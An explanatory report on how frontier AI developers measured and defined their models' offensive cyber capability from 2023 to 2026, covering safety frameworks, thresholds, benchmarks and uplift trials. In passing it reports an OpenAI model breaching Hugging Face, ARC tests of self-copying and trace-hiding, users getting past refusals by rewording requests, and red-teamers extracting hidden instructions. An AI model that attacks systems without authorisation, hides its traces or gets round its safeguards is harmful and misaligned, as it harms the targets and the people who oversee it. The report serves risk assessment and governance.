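# What AI developers have concluded about their models' offensive cyber capability, 2023 to 2026

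## Background: what developers disclose about offensive cyber ability

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, publish assessments of how well each new model can attack computer systems and how dangerous that is. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploiting flaws or moving through a network. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its policy.

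### The documents and their authors

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. GPT-4's card was an appendix to the technical report and covered cybersecurity in little more than a page. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports six cyber benchmarks, supervised attempts on a real browser and operating system, and results from an outside testing firm, Irregular. Cards can also change after publication, and OpenAI revised this one on three dates in its first month.

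The card is based on a safety framework, the developer's standing policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. Legislation has since begun to cover the same subject. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with a California statute on frontier AI and with the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

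In both documents the developer is writing about its own product. It chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. Outsiders can check some of this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for the two Claude models with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It covers the transparency and verifiability of the reporting, not the models themselves. Developers have an incentive to report low capability, which clears the way to release, but also to report high capability, which advertises a powerful product. Sceptics accused Anthropic of using a high verdict to advertise its model Claude Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the answer depended on which skill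 was being considered.

### Finding, exploiting, operating

An imaginary town library has a website where readers renew their loans. Its network also includes the staff computers and a server that stores the record of fines, both of which are behind the website. The library has asked a tester to try to break into the network.

Suppose the tester notices that the renewal page sometimes shows one reader another reader's loans. That is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can abuse. A vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, and so haven't patched, is a zero-day. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control, such as a way for the tester to open any reader's account. Many flaws are of little use to an attacker. Epoch AI reports that the makers of ExploitGym, a benchmark of several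 hundred real vulnerabilities, estimated that only 60 to 70% of them let an attacker run their own code in the default test setting.

An operation is even longer. To cancel a fine, the tester must get from the reader's account to a staff computer and then to the fines server, keeping track of what has worked and abandoning approaches that fail. Small failure rates compound over many steps. A model that got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, with no second tries, would finish about 19% of its runs.

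Models have not gained these skills at the same rate. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, found it strong at vulnerability research and exploitation but not yet able to carry out a full multi-stage operation. It showed knowledge of the individual techniques but could not reliably order them or adapt when something failed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, solved 71.4% of expert-level single tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), but completed the institute's simulated 32-step intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, addressing whether claims about Mythos Preview were hype, judged the model a clear advance in writing exploits but doubted that anyone could yet tell how much better it was at finding flaws.

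### A score, a capability verdict and a risk verdict

If a model opens another user's library account in 6 of 20 test runs, its score is 30%. A capability verdict, such as "the model can break into small, poorly defended websites without help," is a judgment about what that score and other evidence mean for systems outside the test. A risk verdict, such as "libraries face little added danger from our releasing it," also depends on who will have access, what the model will refuse to do and how quickly the developer would notice abuse. It depends too on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with the tools already available. If a free scanning program opens the same accounts, even a high-scoring model may provide little uplift.

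OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out separate steps for testing a model, judging its capability and deciding whether to release it. Staff run automated tests on each covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a capability threshold. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence, including doubts about the tests, and can ask for deeper work by human experts. If the panel finds that the model has crossed the threshold, a separate Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The panel then recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leadership decides.

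Findings about the same model can therefore seem to conflict without contradicting each other. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" and in the same sentence placed it below High. It also found that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The Critical rating alone would make the release seem reckless, but a reader who doesn't know about it may miss how much now depends on the safeguards.

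OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could help with many crimes without reaching that threshold. OpenAI says that its wider safety measures also cover lesser harms, but a finding of acceptable risk under the framework applies only to severe harm. People sometimes misread it as a finding about crime in general.

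### Testing with the safeguards off

Most released models decline plainly malicious requests, so a model may score zero on a hacking test whether or not it is able to pass. That score would measure its refusals, which users can sometimes get around by rewording their requests. Testers therefore often use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. OpenAI's framework requires near-zero refusals and the strongest available settings in these tests, so that the result approximates what a determined attacker could get from the model.

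Adjusting for refusals can change a model's score substantially. On a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions in OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 48.44% before the adjustment and 63.46% after it.

The drawback of this method is that the published number applies to a version of the model that most customers cannot get. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* that its charts reflect the model available to users of its Daybreak Blue programme, and that the default version differs. Daybreak Blue is a form of vetted access, in which a developer releases a model's stronger cyber functions only to defenders whose identity it has checked.

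Testers sometimes weaken the target as well, which makes the model look more capable than it is. Turning off the model's own safeguards, by contrast, brings its score closer to what a serious attacker would get. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but the testers had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which confines what a web page can do. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would have needed more than the one flaw Astra exploited. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark ExploitGym turns off the target software's usual protections, while a similar one, ExploitBench, leaves them on.

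### Tools, budgets and repeated attempts

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. How well it attacks depends heavily on that scaffold. Testers for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* had found the model poor at building exploits, but *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes GPT-4, set up as an agent with tools, exploiting all but two of a small set of publicly known flaws (87%). Every other model and scanner in that comparison exploited none. The scaffold cannot explain the whole difference between the two GPT-4 results, because the tasks differed and the agent worked from written descriptions of the flaws. Still, OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since someone may later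 build a better scaffold.

The token budget has a similar effect. Tokens are the fragments of text, about the size of a short word, that models read and write, and testers cap how many an attempt may use. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute had been using a cap of 2.5 million for its shorter tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular argue that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models at all. The Decoder, a news site, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens.

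The shorter tasks, by contrast, are saturated, meaning that the newest models score so close to the maximum that the tasks no longer distinguish between them. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of these tasks, even under the 2.5-million cap.

Then there is the number of tries. Testers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

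pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model breaks into a library user's account in one attempt out of ten, its pass@1 is 10%. Its pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. A system card could truthfully report either figure.

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate pass@k from a finite number of runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual method. Run the task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. Then

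pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success; the published score averages it over the tasks. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives a biased answer.

When pass@k is calculated from few runs, a single success can produce a high score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each of its capture-the-flag exercises, contained puzzles that a model solves by recovering a hidden string, and reported pass@12. By Chen and colleagues' formula, one success in 16 attempts gives an exercise a pass@12 of 75%, and two give 95%. OpenAI's wording, "over the best set of rollouts", leaves some doubt about whether it used this formula. AISI mostly reports pass@1, and Anthropic used pass@8 for a test on financial contracts that run as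 code, so comparing these figures is a poor way to tell which model is better.

An average can also mislead because it doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. A model with a pass@1 of 10% might have a one in ten chance of solving each task on any attempt, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never the rest. Allowing twelve attempts per task would raise the first model's score to 72% but leave the second's at 10%.

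Which k matters depends on the attacker. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that can pick out the one correct answer among k. That is a strong assumption for ordinary programming. One of their models produced a correct program within 100 samples on 77.5% of problems, but the figure fell to 44.5% when a single sample was selected using the model's own confidence. An attacker can more easily tell which attempt worked, because a successful one opens the account. A high k is a fair measure if the tester at the library can work on a private copy of the website, but pass@1 is much more accurate if every failed attempt on the live site sets off an alarm.

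Developers draw on seven main kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spots.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testing: specialists probe the model by hand | Whether the model gives a skilled person uplift | How often it would succeed; small exercises are hard to repeat |
| Capture-the-flag exercises | Command of single techniques, until saturation | Whether the model can attack a live, defended network |
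| Exploit benchmarks | Skill at turning a known flaw into access | Skill at finding the flaw |
| Discovery of real vulnerabilities | That a model can find flaws people had missed | What an older model would have found for the same money |
| Cyber ranges: simulated networks with a set objective | Ability to chain many steps | Success against staff who notice and respond, if the range has none |
| Threat intelligence reports: a developer's account of malicious use on its own service | That attackers use models, and for what | Misuse the developer failed to detect |
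| Real incidents | Effects on systems that nobody built as a test | How often such events would happen in normal use |

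## How frameworks define high and critical cyber capability

A developer rates a model High or Critical by comparing its evidence with a definition in its safety framework, usually a sentence or two long. OpenAI wrote its definitions in December 2023, rewrote them in April 2025, and applied the second version to Astra in 2026. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic described dangerous cyber ability but deliberately set no threshold for it. The wording matters because models with quite different skills can meet the same definition, and one model can meet one company's description but not another's.

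### OpenAI's four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded cyber risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A Low model helped attackers mainly with non-programming tasks, such as translation or picking out useful facts from confidential documents, and could not meaningfully carry out any part of an attack. OpenAI left vulnerability discovery out of the test for this level because, it reasoned, the harm came from building and using an exploit. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them might therefore still be Low.

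OpenAI defined a Medium model as one that made attackers more productive, for example by more than halving the time needed for key tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network towards a goal, or staying undetected. OpenAI argued that carrying out an attack is a scarce skill that people mostly learn from experience, so a model that replaced or sped up a professional would make attacks better or more numerous.

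A model could reach OpenAI's High level either by using tools to find high-value exploits against hardened targets and demonstrate them without human help, or by carrying out a whole operation by itself from a detailed strategy. A hardened target is one whose owners have taken steps to make it difficult to attack. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was one that takes over an iPhone without the victim tapping anything. Weaker exploits that attackers could already buy cheaply did not count, because a model that produced them would not remove a real bottleneck.

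Critical also had two alternative criteria. The model could find and build working zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or it could plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Read literally, the first was almost impossible to meet, because a model that failed on one obscure program would not qualify. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, welcomed the document but objected that its Critical thresholds in general seemed too high, given the harm a mistake could cause.

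OpenAI scored each model on this scale before and after mitigations. It could release a model only if the score after mitigations was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower.

### The rewrite of April 2025

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in its operations. The remaining levels measure capability rather than risk. A model rated High can now be released if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, whereas the 2023 rules required mitigations to bring the rating itself down to Medium.

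| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps mainly with non-programming work; cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack | Dropped |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time that key tasks take | Dropped |
| High | Unaided, finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against hardened targets, or completes a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities |
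| Critical | Unaided, builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for all software, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, except that "all software projects" becomes "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

The new High threshold is easier to reach in some respects. The target need only be reasonably hardened, and the vulnerability need only be useful in a real operation, whereas the 2023 version required something as rare as the iPhone exploit. The new threshold is harder to reach in one respect, because it requires exploitation, while the earlier version accepted a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw can be abused. OpenAI's stated worry also changed. In 2025 it was mostly about the volume of attacks, since a High model might upset the balance between attackers and defenders by automating familiar kinds of attack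 and multiplying them.

The words "including by" suggest that the two kinds of automation are examples, so a model that removes a bottleneck in some other way would also be High. But OpenAI gives no example of another way, and the two kinds could be meant as the full list, which would exclude such a model.

OpenAI changed "all" to "many" in its definition of Critical, replacing a condition that no model could realistically meet with one that is open to argument. The explanation beside the new definition still describes a model with exploits "for all software", although it now says this "could" lead to catastrophe, where the 2023 text said "would".

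OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before it uses one widely inside the company. For Critical models, it committed to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

### What Critical requires, word by word

Either condition is enough for a Critical rating, and a model can meet one without having the skills for the other. A model that writes exploits can meet the first even if it couldn't navigate a network. Meeting the second requires devising a new plan of attack and carrying it out, which a model can do without discovering any zero-days. A Critical rating therefore doesn't show which of these things a model can do. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September 2026, it restated both conditions without naming the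 one it was relying on. Its plain-language summary, about finding unknown flaws and exploiting them across well-protected systems, matches the first.

OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". The expert assessments it cited for Astra covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, alongside benchmark results. Both kinds of software run on an enormous number of machines, so breaking them opens many systems in one sense, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument or explain how it counted. The definition also uses the word "critical", and the risks listed beside it are attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. A browser is a common way into such places, but an attacker with a working browser exploit would still need further steps to control a power station.

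The framework doesn't define "hardened" either. OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, which implies that Critical targets are better defended, but a tester can't tell from the text where a particular company network belongs. "Hardened" might mean only that the software is up to date, or it might also require a security team watching for intruders. Such a team makes a network much harder to attack, and few tests include one.

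"Without human intervention" looks like the strictest phrase in the definition. Someone always has to supply tools and pick a target, so the phrase can only sensibly apply to what happens afterwards. If the tester at the library gives a model the website's address on Friday and finds the exploit finished on Monday, the model has clearly worked without intervention. If she also gives it two hints over the weekend to steer it away from a dead end, the attempt no longer meets the framework's wording. It would still seem to fit OpenAI's September summary, which describes a model that works without a person "guiding each step". The summary is probably just a looser paraphrase for the public, but the difference would matter in a close case.

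The second condition requires the strategy to be novel. OpenAI's examples of novel operations involve new zero-days or new methods of command and control, which is how an attacker sends instructions to compromised computers. A model that perfectly executed a textbook intrusion against a hardened bank would not meet this condition, however much it stole, and would count as High. This is consistent with the distinction OpenAI drew in 2025, in which High capability significantly increases existing risks, while Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind "with no ready precedent". The distinction is less convincing as a ranking of harm, because a familiar attack repeated ten thousand times could do more damage than a single new one.

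Neither condition specifies a success rate or a budget. A model "can" build an exploit whether it succeeds once in a hundred attempts at great expense or every time for a few dollars. Pass@1 and pass@12 would both be legitimate evidence, and OpenAI's safety panel has to decide how much weight to give each.

### How OpenAI applied the definitions in 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) quoted the 2025 definition and said the company could not rule out that Astra met it. Under this standard, a model can be treated as Critical without proof that it has crossed the threshold, if the tests that might have cleared it were too easy or too few.

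OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal-compliance document, reports that OpenAI had already treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out the possibility, even without direct evidence. The document also explains that a poor score on an automated test can help rule out a capability, but a good score does not establish it. OpenAI calls the scores it sets in advance "indicative thresholds", and it looks more closely at a model that reaches one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses alert thresholds. Reaching one means that a model may be getting close to one of the company's capability levels, which is a weaker finding than reaching the level itself.

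The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has its own three-tier scale for cyber offence. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. Tier 2 repeats the definition of High but adds that the model must give substantial uplift to "small organizations" by removing bottlenecks. Its examples are also more demanding than the 2025 text, since they mention technical novelty, campaigns that are either long and stealthy or short and aggressive, and consistent performance across operations. Tier 1 covers everything below that, from help no better than public resources to "material technical assistance" in live operations using known methods. This is roughly the range that the 2023 framework split between Low and Medium.

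In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. The post contained no new definitions of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was under way, after the Astra finding and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another OpenAI model. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the 2025 wording. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report based on The Verge, explained a later Critical rating, for a specialised security model, using the first condition, unchanged since 2025. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from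 research through internal use to public release, as the August post had said the revised framework would.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but the September announcement mentions no new edition. The announcement does describe two dangers that safeguards for a Critical model must cover, malicious users and the model acting without authorisation. OpenAI may regard this as the specification required by its rule on halting development. But the company wrote it after building Astra, while preparing to release the model, so nobody outside could check Astra against a standard fixed beforehand.

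### Anthropic's capability under investigation

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. Anthropic grouped the safeguards triggered by these thresholds into numbered AI Safety Levels. Cyber capability was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" and might call for stronger safeguards later.

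Anthropic called the entry Cyber Operations and described it as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. This description is about as specific as OpenAI's for High, but no test result would automatically require a higher safety level. Anthropic committed to consult experts, run tests before or after release, record any important results, and consider giving some users less access than others. It had used the same wording in version 2.1, six weeks earlier.

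Anthropic's main reason for delaying a cyber threshold was that it did not yet know where the threshold should be or what safeguards should go with it. It added that by the time models had the relevant cyber abilities, stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. That is a reasonable ground for delay if defenders benefit as much as attackers. But without a cyber threshold, readers of a 2025 Anthropic report could learn nothing about cyber risk from a sentence such as "the model did not cross a threshold".

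In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that capability levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous" in practice than expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but Anthropic could not determine with the available testing methods whether they had passed them. It applied the safeguards anyway, much as OpenAI did under its "cannot rule out" standard, but found it hard to make a strong case for action to governments and other companies while it was uncertain itself. Its example was biology, but the difficulty applies at least as much to a definition of cyber capability that relies on words like "sophisticated" and "hard-to-detect".

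Version 3 relies more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They are supposed to explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and its safeguards relate to each other. A report can cover cyber risk even without a cyber threshold. Anthropic's version history (2026) describes three revisions up to May 2026, which clarified the threshold for AI research, added rules on outside review and revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The notes on version 3 and its revisions don't announce a threshold for cyber.

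### Autonomy, uplift and outcome

These definitions differ in how far they measure the model's autonomy and how far they measure uplift to human attackers. Both conditions for Critical test autonomy, meaning what the model can do without human help, as did the 2023 definition of High. The old Medium level measured uplift by comparing a human attacker who has the model with the same attacker without it. The 2025 definition of High mixes uplift with automation. The phrase "removes existing bottlenecks" describes uplift to attackers, but the two routes OpenAI lists are both forms of automation. Anthropic's phrase "enhance or automate" explicitly covers both.

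OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a research category, separate from the cyber thresholds, for models that can pursue a long sequence of actions, sufficient for an attack at the High level, without human direction. This category would hardly be needed if High already required that much independence, which suggests that a model can reach High while a person is still directing it.

Measuring uplift requires a baseline, but OpenAI's cyber definition of High does not specify a date for one. It refers only to "existing" bottlenecks, whereas the biological definition compares the model with the tools available in 2021. If last year's model already removed a bottleneck, this year's arguably removes nothing, so each new model could look harmless compared with the one before. OpenAI partly addresses this problem elsewhere in the framework, where it gives 2021 as an example date for judging whether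 a harm was already possible.

Outcome-based definitions start from the damage a model could help cause. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta first identifies the outcomes to be prevented and then assesses whether a model would make them possible. OpenAI uses outcomes to decide which subjects need thresholds, but its two documents set very different levels of harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires only that a model contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm is hundreds of times higher in dollar terms, so an attack that shut down one large company for a month could plausibly meet the first threshold and fall far short of the second.

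### Three hard cases

A model might discover an unknown flaw in the software behind the library's website and write a working exploit for it, but never reach the fines server. It can still be High under OpenAI's 2025 wording, because it automates discovery and exploitation, and the wording does not require moving through a network. If it can do the same against many hardened critical systems, it is Critical, even if it has never completed an intrusion. It also fits Anthropic's description, which includes finding new exploit chains as an example. In Irregular's assessment, GPT-5.2-Codex had a milder form of this profile. A model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them meets neither of OpenAI's thresholds by these routes, although a competent human attacker could exploit the flaws it finds.

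The next case is a model that always breaks into undefended networks but fails wherever the software is up to date. It cannot meet the second condition for Critical, and it doesn't automate operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* it would probably belong in Tier 1, whose examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Anthropic's description also seems to exclude it, because attacks on unguarded networks need not be sophisticated. Yet many small organisations, like the library, have old software and no security staff. Someone could argue that this model is High because cheap automated attacks on thousands of them remove a bottleneck to scaling, which the opening words of OpenAI's definition describe. The text supports both answers. The qualifiers about hardening concern the difficulty of a single attack, but the danger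 from this model would come from the number of attacks.

Suppose a model never acts alone but makes experts faster. In 2023 OpenAI had a risk level for such a model, Medium, but it was ambiguous how the speedup should be measured. If an intrusion takes an expert 40 hours, including 10 spent adapting an exploit, and the model cuts those 10 hours to 4, the expert does that task two and a half times as fast. That is comfortably above OpenAI's example of a Medium threshold. But the whole intrusion still takes 34 hours, so the expert can complete only about 18% more intrusions in a year. OpenAI wrote of time saved on "key cyber operation tasks", which suggests measuring the speedup on individual tasks, but the increase in completed intrusions is closer to what a potential victim would care about.

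Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has had no separate level for a model that speeds up experts without automating their work. Such a model is High if speeding up experts counts as removing a bottleneck, and otherwise it is below every threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, identified the problem soon after the rewrite. It said models might "massively boost humans" before they automated anything, which a threshold built on automation could miss. The post also called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. But it judged cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that customers reach only through the developer's own servers, because small abuses would probably come to light before large ones and the developer could then withdraw the model. This depends on the developer noticing the misuse, and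 an expert who works faster with a model's help may look much like any other programmer.

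## Expert testing and the first verdicts, 2023 to mid-2024

OpenAI had not yet written a safety framework when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it had no High or Critical level to compare the model with. To reach its first verdict on cyber capability, it hired specialists to experiment with the model and summarised their findings. Over the next sixteen months, Anthropic added a numerical threshold and Meta ran a trial with human subjects. All three companies concluded that their models gave attackers little help, but they did not all mean the same thing by "little help".

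### GPT-4 and its expert testers

From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for red teaming, which means looking for ways a system can fail or do harm. Their fields ranged from education to nuclear risk, and OpenAI didn't say how many worked on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity experts looked at social engineering (tricking people into giving away access) and at how well GPT-4 could find and exploit vulnerabilities.

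GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It did poorly at building exploits for them and was less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed these weaknesses to the limited context window and the model's tendency to make things up.

The results for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software, were more mixed. GPT-4 struggled to list suitable targets or use recent information. But it wrote realistic messages when a tester supplied background on the target, and one expert used it to draft emails aimed at the employees of a particular company. OpenAI concluded overall that GPT-4's cyber capabilities were "not vastly superior to previous generations of LLMs" (large language models), but that the model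 continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps of a successful cyberattack".

The verdict is fairly careful, but outsiders had little way to check it. OpenAI gave no success rate for the cyber tests and didn't say how many programs the experts had tried. Its weapons testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research, but the cyber findings included no such comparison.

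The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, separately tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. Its tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding the model's traces on a server. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and found the model ineffective. But ARC had only early versions, which it could not fine-tune (train further for the task). The version OpenAI released had a longer context window and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that no one could reliably judge that version until ARC had fine-tuned and tested it.

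### Claude 3's threshold and Gemini's red team

Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* in July 2023, the same month it released Claude 2. The post described more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts and estimated that learning a model's true capabilities in any one field would take at least 100 hours. It gave no verdict on cyber capability, and mentioned cybersecurity only as part of a commitment to future testing that Anthropic had just joined at the White House.

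Anthropic gave a verdict on Claude 3 in March 2024. It then had a numerical threshold for cyber capability, which its 2025 policy lacked. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes tests on a version of Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, that rarely refused requests. Some tasks asked the model to locate and describe an advanced flaw in a codebase, and others asked for a working exploit. To reach ASL-3, the safety level that would have required stronger safeguards, Opus had to succeed at least once in five tries in at least two of six classes of task. Security researchers also had to agree that the successful transcripts showed a professional's intuition.

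Opus scored 30% on one discovery task, but Anthropic's advisers read the transcripts and were not concerned. The model had needed substantial hints, and the task assumed that the attacker had already reached the last, difficult step. Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the tests and tended to try one generic exploit after another. With detailed hints about the exploit's structure, it often wrote a script that needed only a few corrections to work.

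Another five tasks tested Opus's ability to survive without human help. They included stealing users' keys from a mock online service and writing a program that spreads to undefended machines. Opus failed at least three of the five. Anthropic concluded that its cyber, biology and autonomy tests together showed "no indicators of catastrophic risk", but added that they did not rule out such a risk.

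The numerical part of the cyber threshold was easy to meet, since a model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts. So the verdict depended heavily on how the experts interpreted the transcripts, and Anthropic didn't say how many experts there were. The experts were probably right to discount a success that needed hints, if the question was whether Opus could replace a security researcher. But a skilled attacker could supply such hints, so the same transcripts suggest that Opus might already have saved a professional some work.

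Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes red teaming in which testers attacked the model itself, for example to make it reveal its hidden instructions. Such tests show how well a model resists attackers, not how much it could help them. Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong studied offensive skill in a paper on dangerous capabilities in early 2024. At about the same time, University of Illinois researchers judged in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that the DeepMind agent performed substantially worse than their own GPT-4 agent. They guessed that the prompt explained most of the difference, but they couldn't be sure because DeepMind had not published the details of its agent.

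### Meta's trial with human attackers

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) measured uplift directly by giving human attackers Llama 3 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models. Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed the study. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half, whom the study treated as novices, had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

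Each participant spent an hour trying to take over a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with both a search engine and the model. The model had no moderation and ran in a chat window, so participants copied text between it and their own terminals. The researchers divided each attack into four phases: scanning the network, identifying a possible way in, using it, and gaining full administrator control.

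The 31 novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22%. No novice completed all four phases in either hour. Novices who reached the same phase in both hours finished it about nine minutes faster with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, though they were slightly faster on the phases they reached in both hours.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.34 for the novices and 0.75 for the experts. If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the novices' in about a third of such studies.

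The cause of the gap among the novices is unclear. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine each person attacked first, but participants always used the model in the second hour, after an hour's practice, which would tend to exaggerate its benefit. Other features could have hidden a benefit. Some sessions overran, which may have left people short of time in the second hour, and one participant waited for the model to finish its long answers because observers were recording them. Both machines were among the easiest on the training site that hosted them, so the trial provides little evidence about harder targets.

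Of the 31 novices, 22 said the model helped them learn faster or more efficiently, but participants' opinions of the model correlated only very weakly with how much faster they actually worked. This is some reason for caution about the verdict on GPT-4, which also relied on testers' impressions. OpenAI's testers, however, were specialists judging the quality of a model's output rather than their own speed.

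Wan and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3 could carry out a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows server by itself. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In 85 runs, the model was good at identifying running services, but none of its exploits worked. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low. Meta's main paper on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported that the human trial showed "insignificant uplift over having open access to the internet without an LLM".

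### What "no meaningful uplift" can mean

People often sum up findings like these by saying that a model gives attackers "no meaningful uplift". That can mean that the model adds nothing to the tools attackers already have, which is close to what OpenAI said of GPT-4's ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Whether this is true depends on who is using the model. A model that only does what a scanning program does wouldn't help the tester at the library, but it might greatly help a librarian who has never managed to get the scanner working.

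It also depends on which tools count as existing. In a phishing simulation, human graders rated Llama 3 405B's persuasiveness at 2.62 out of 5 on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo's at 2.90. Wan and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than the alternatives already available. That may well be right about the effect of releasing one more model. But competitors' models are a baseline that changes over time, like the "existing" bottlenecks in OpenAI's definition of High.

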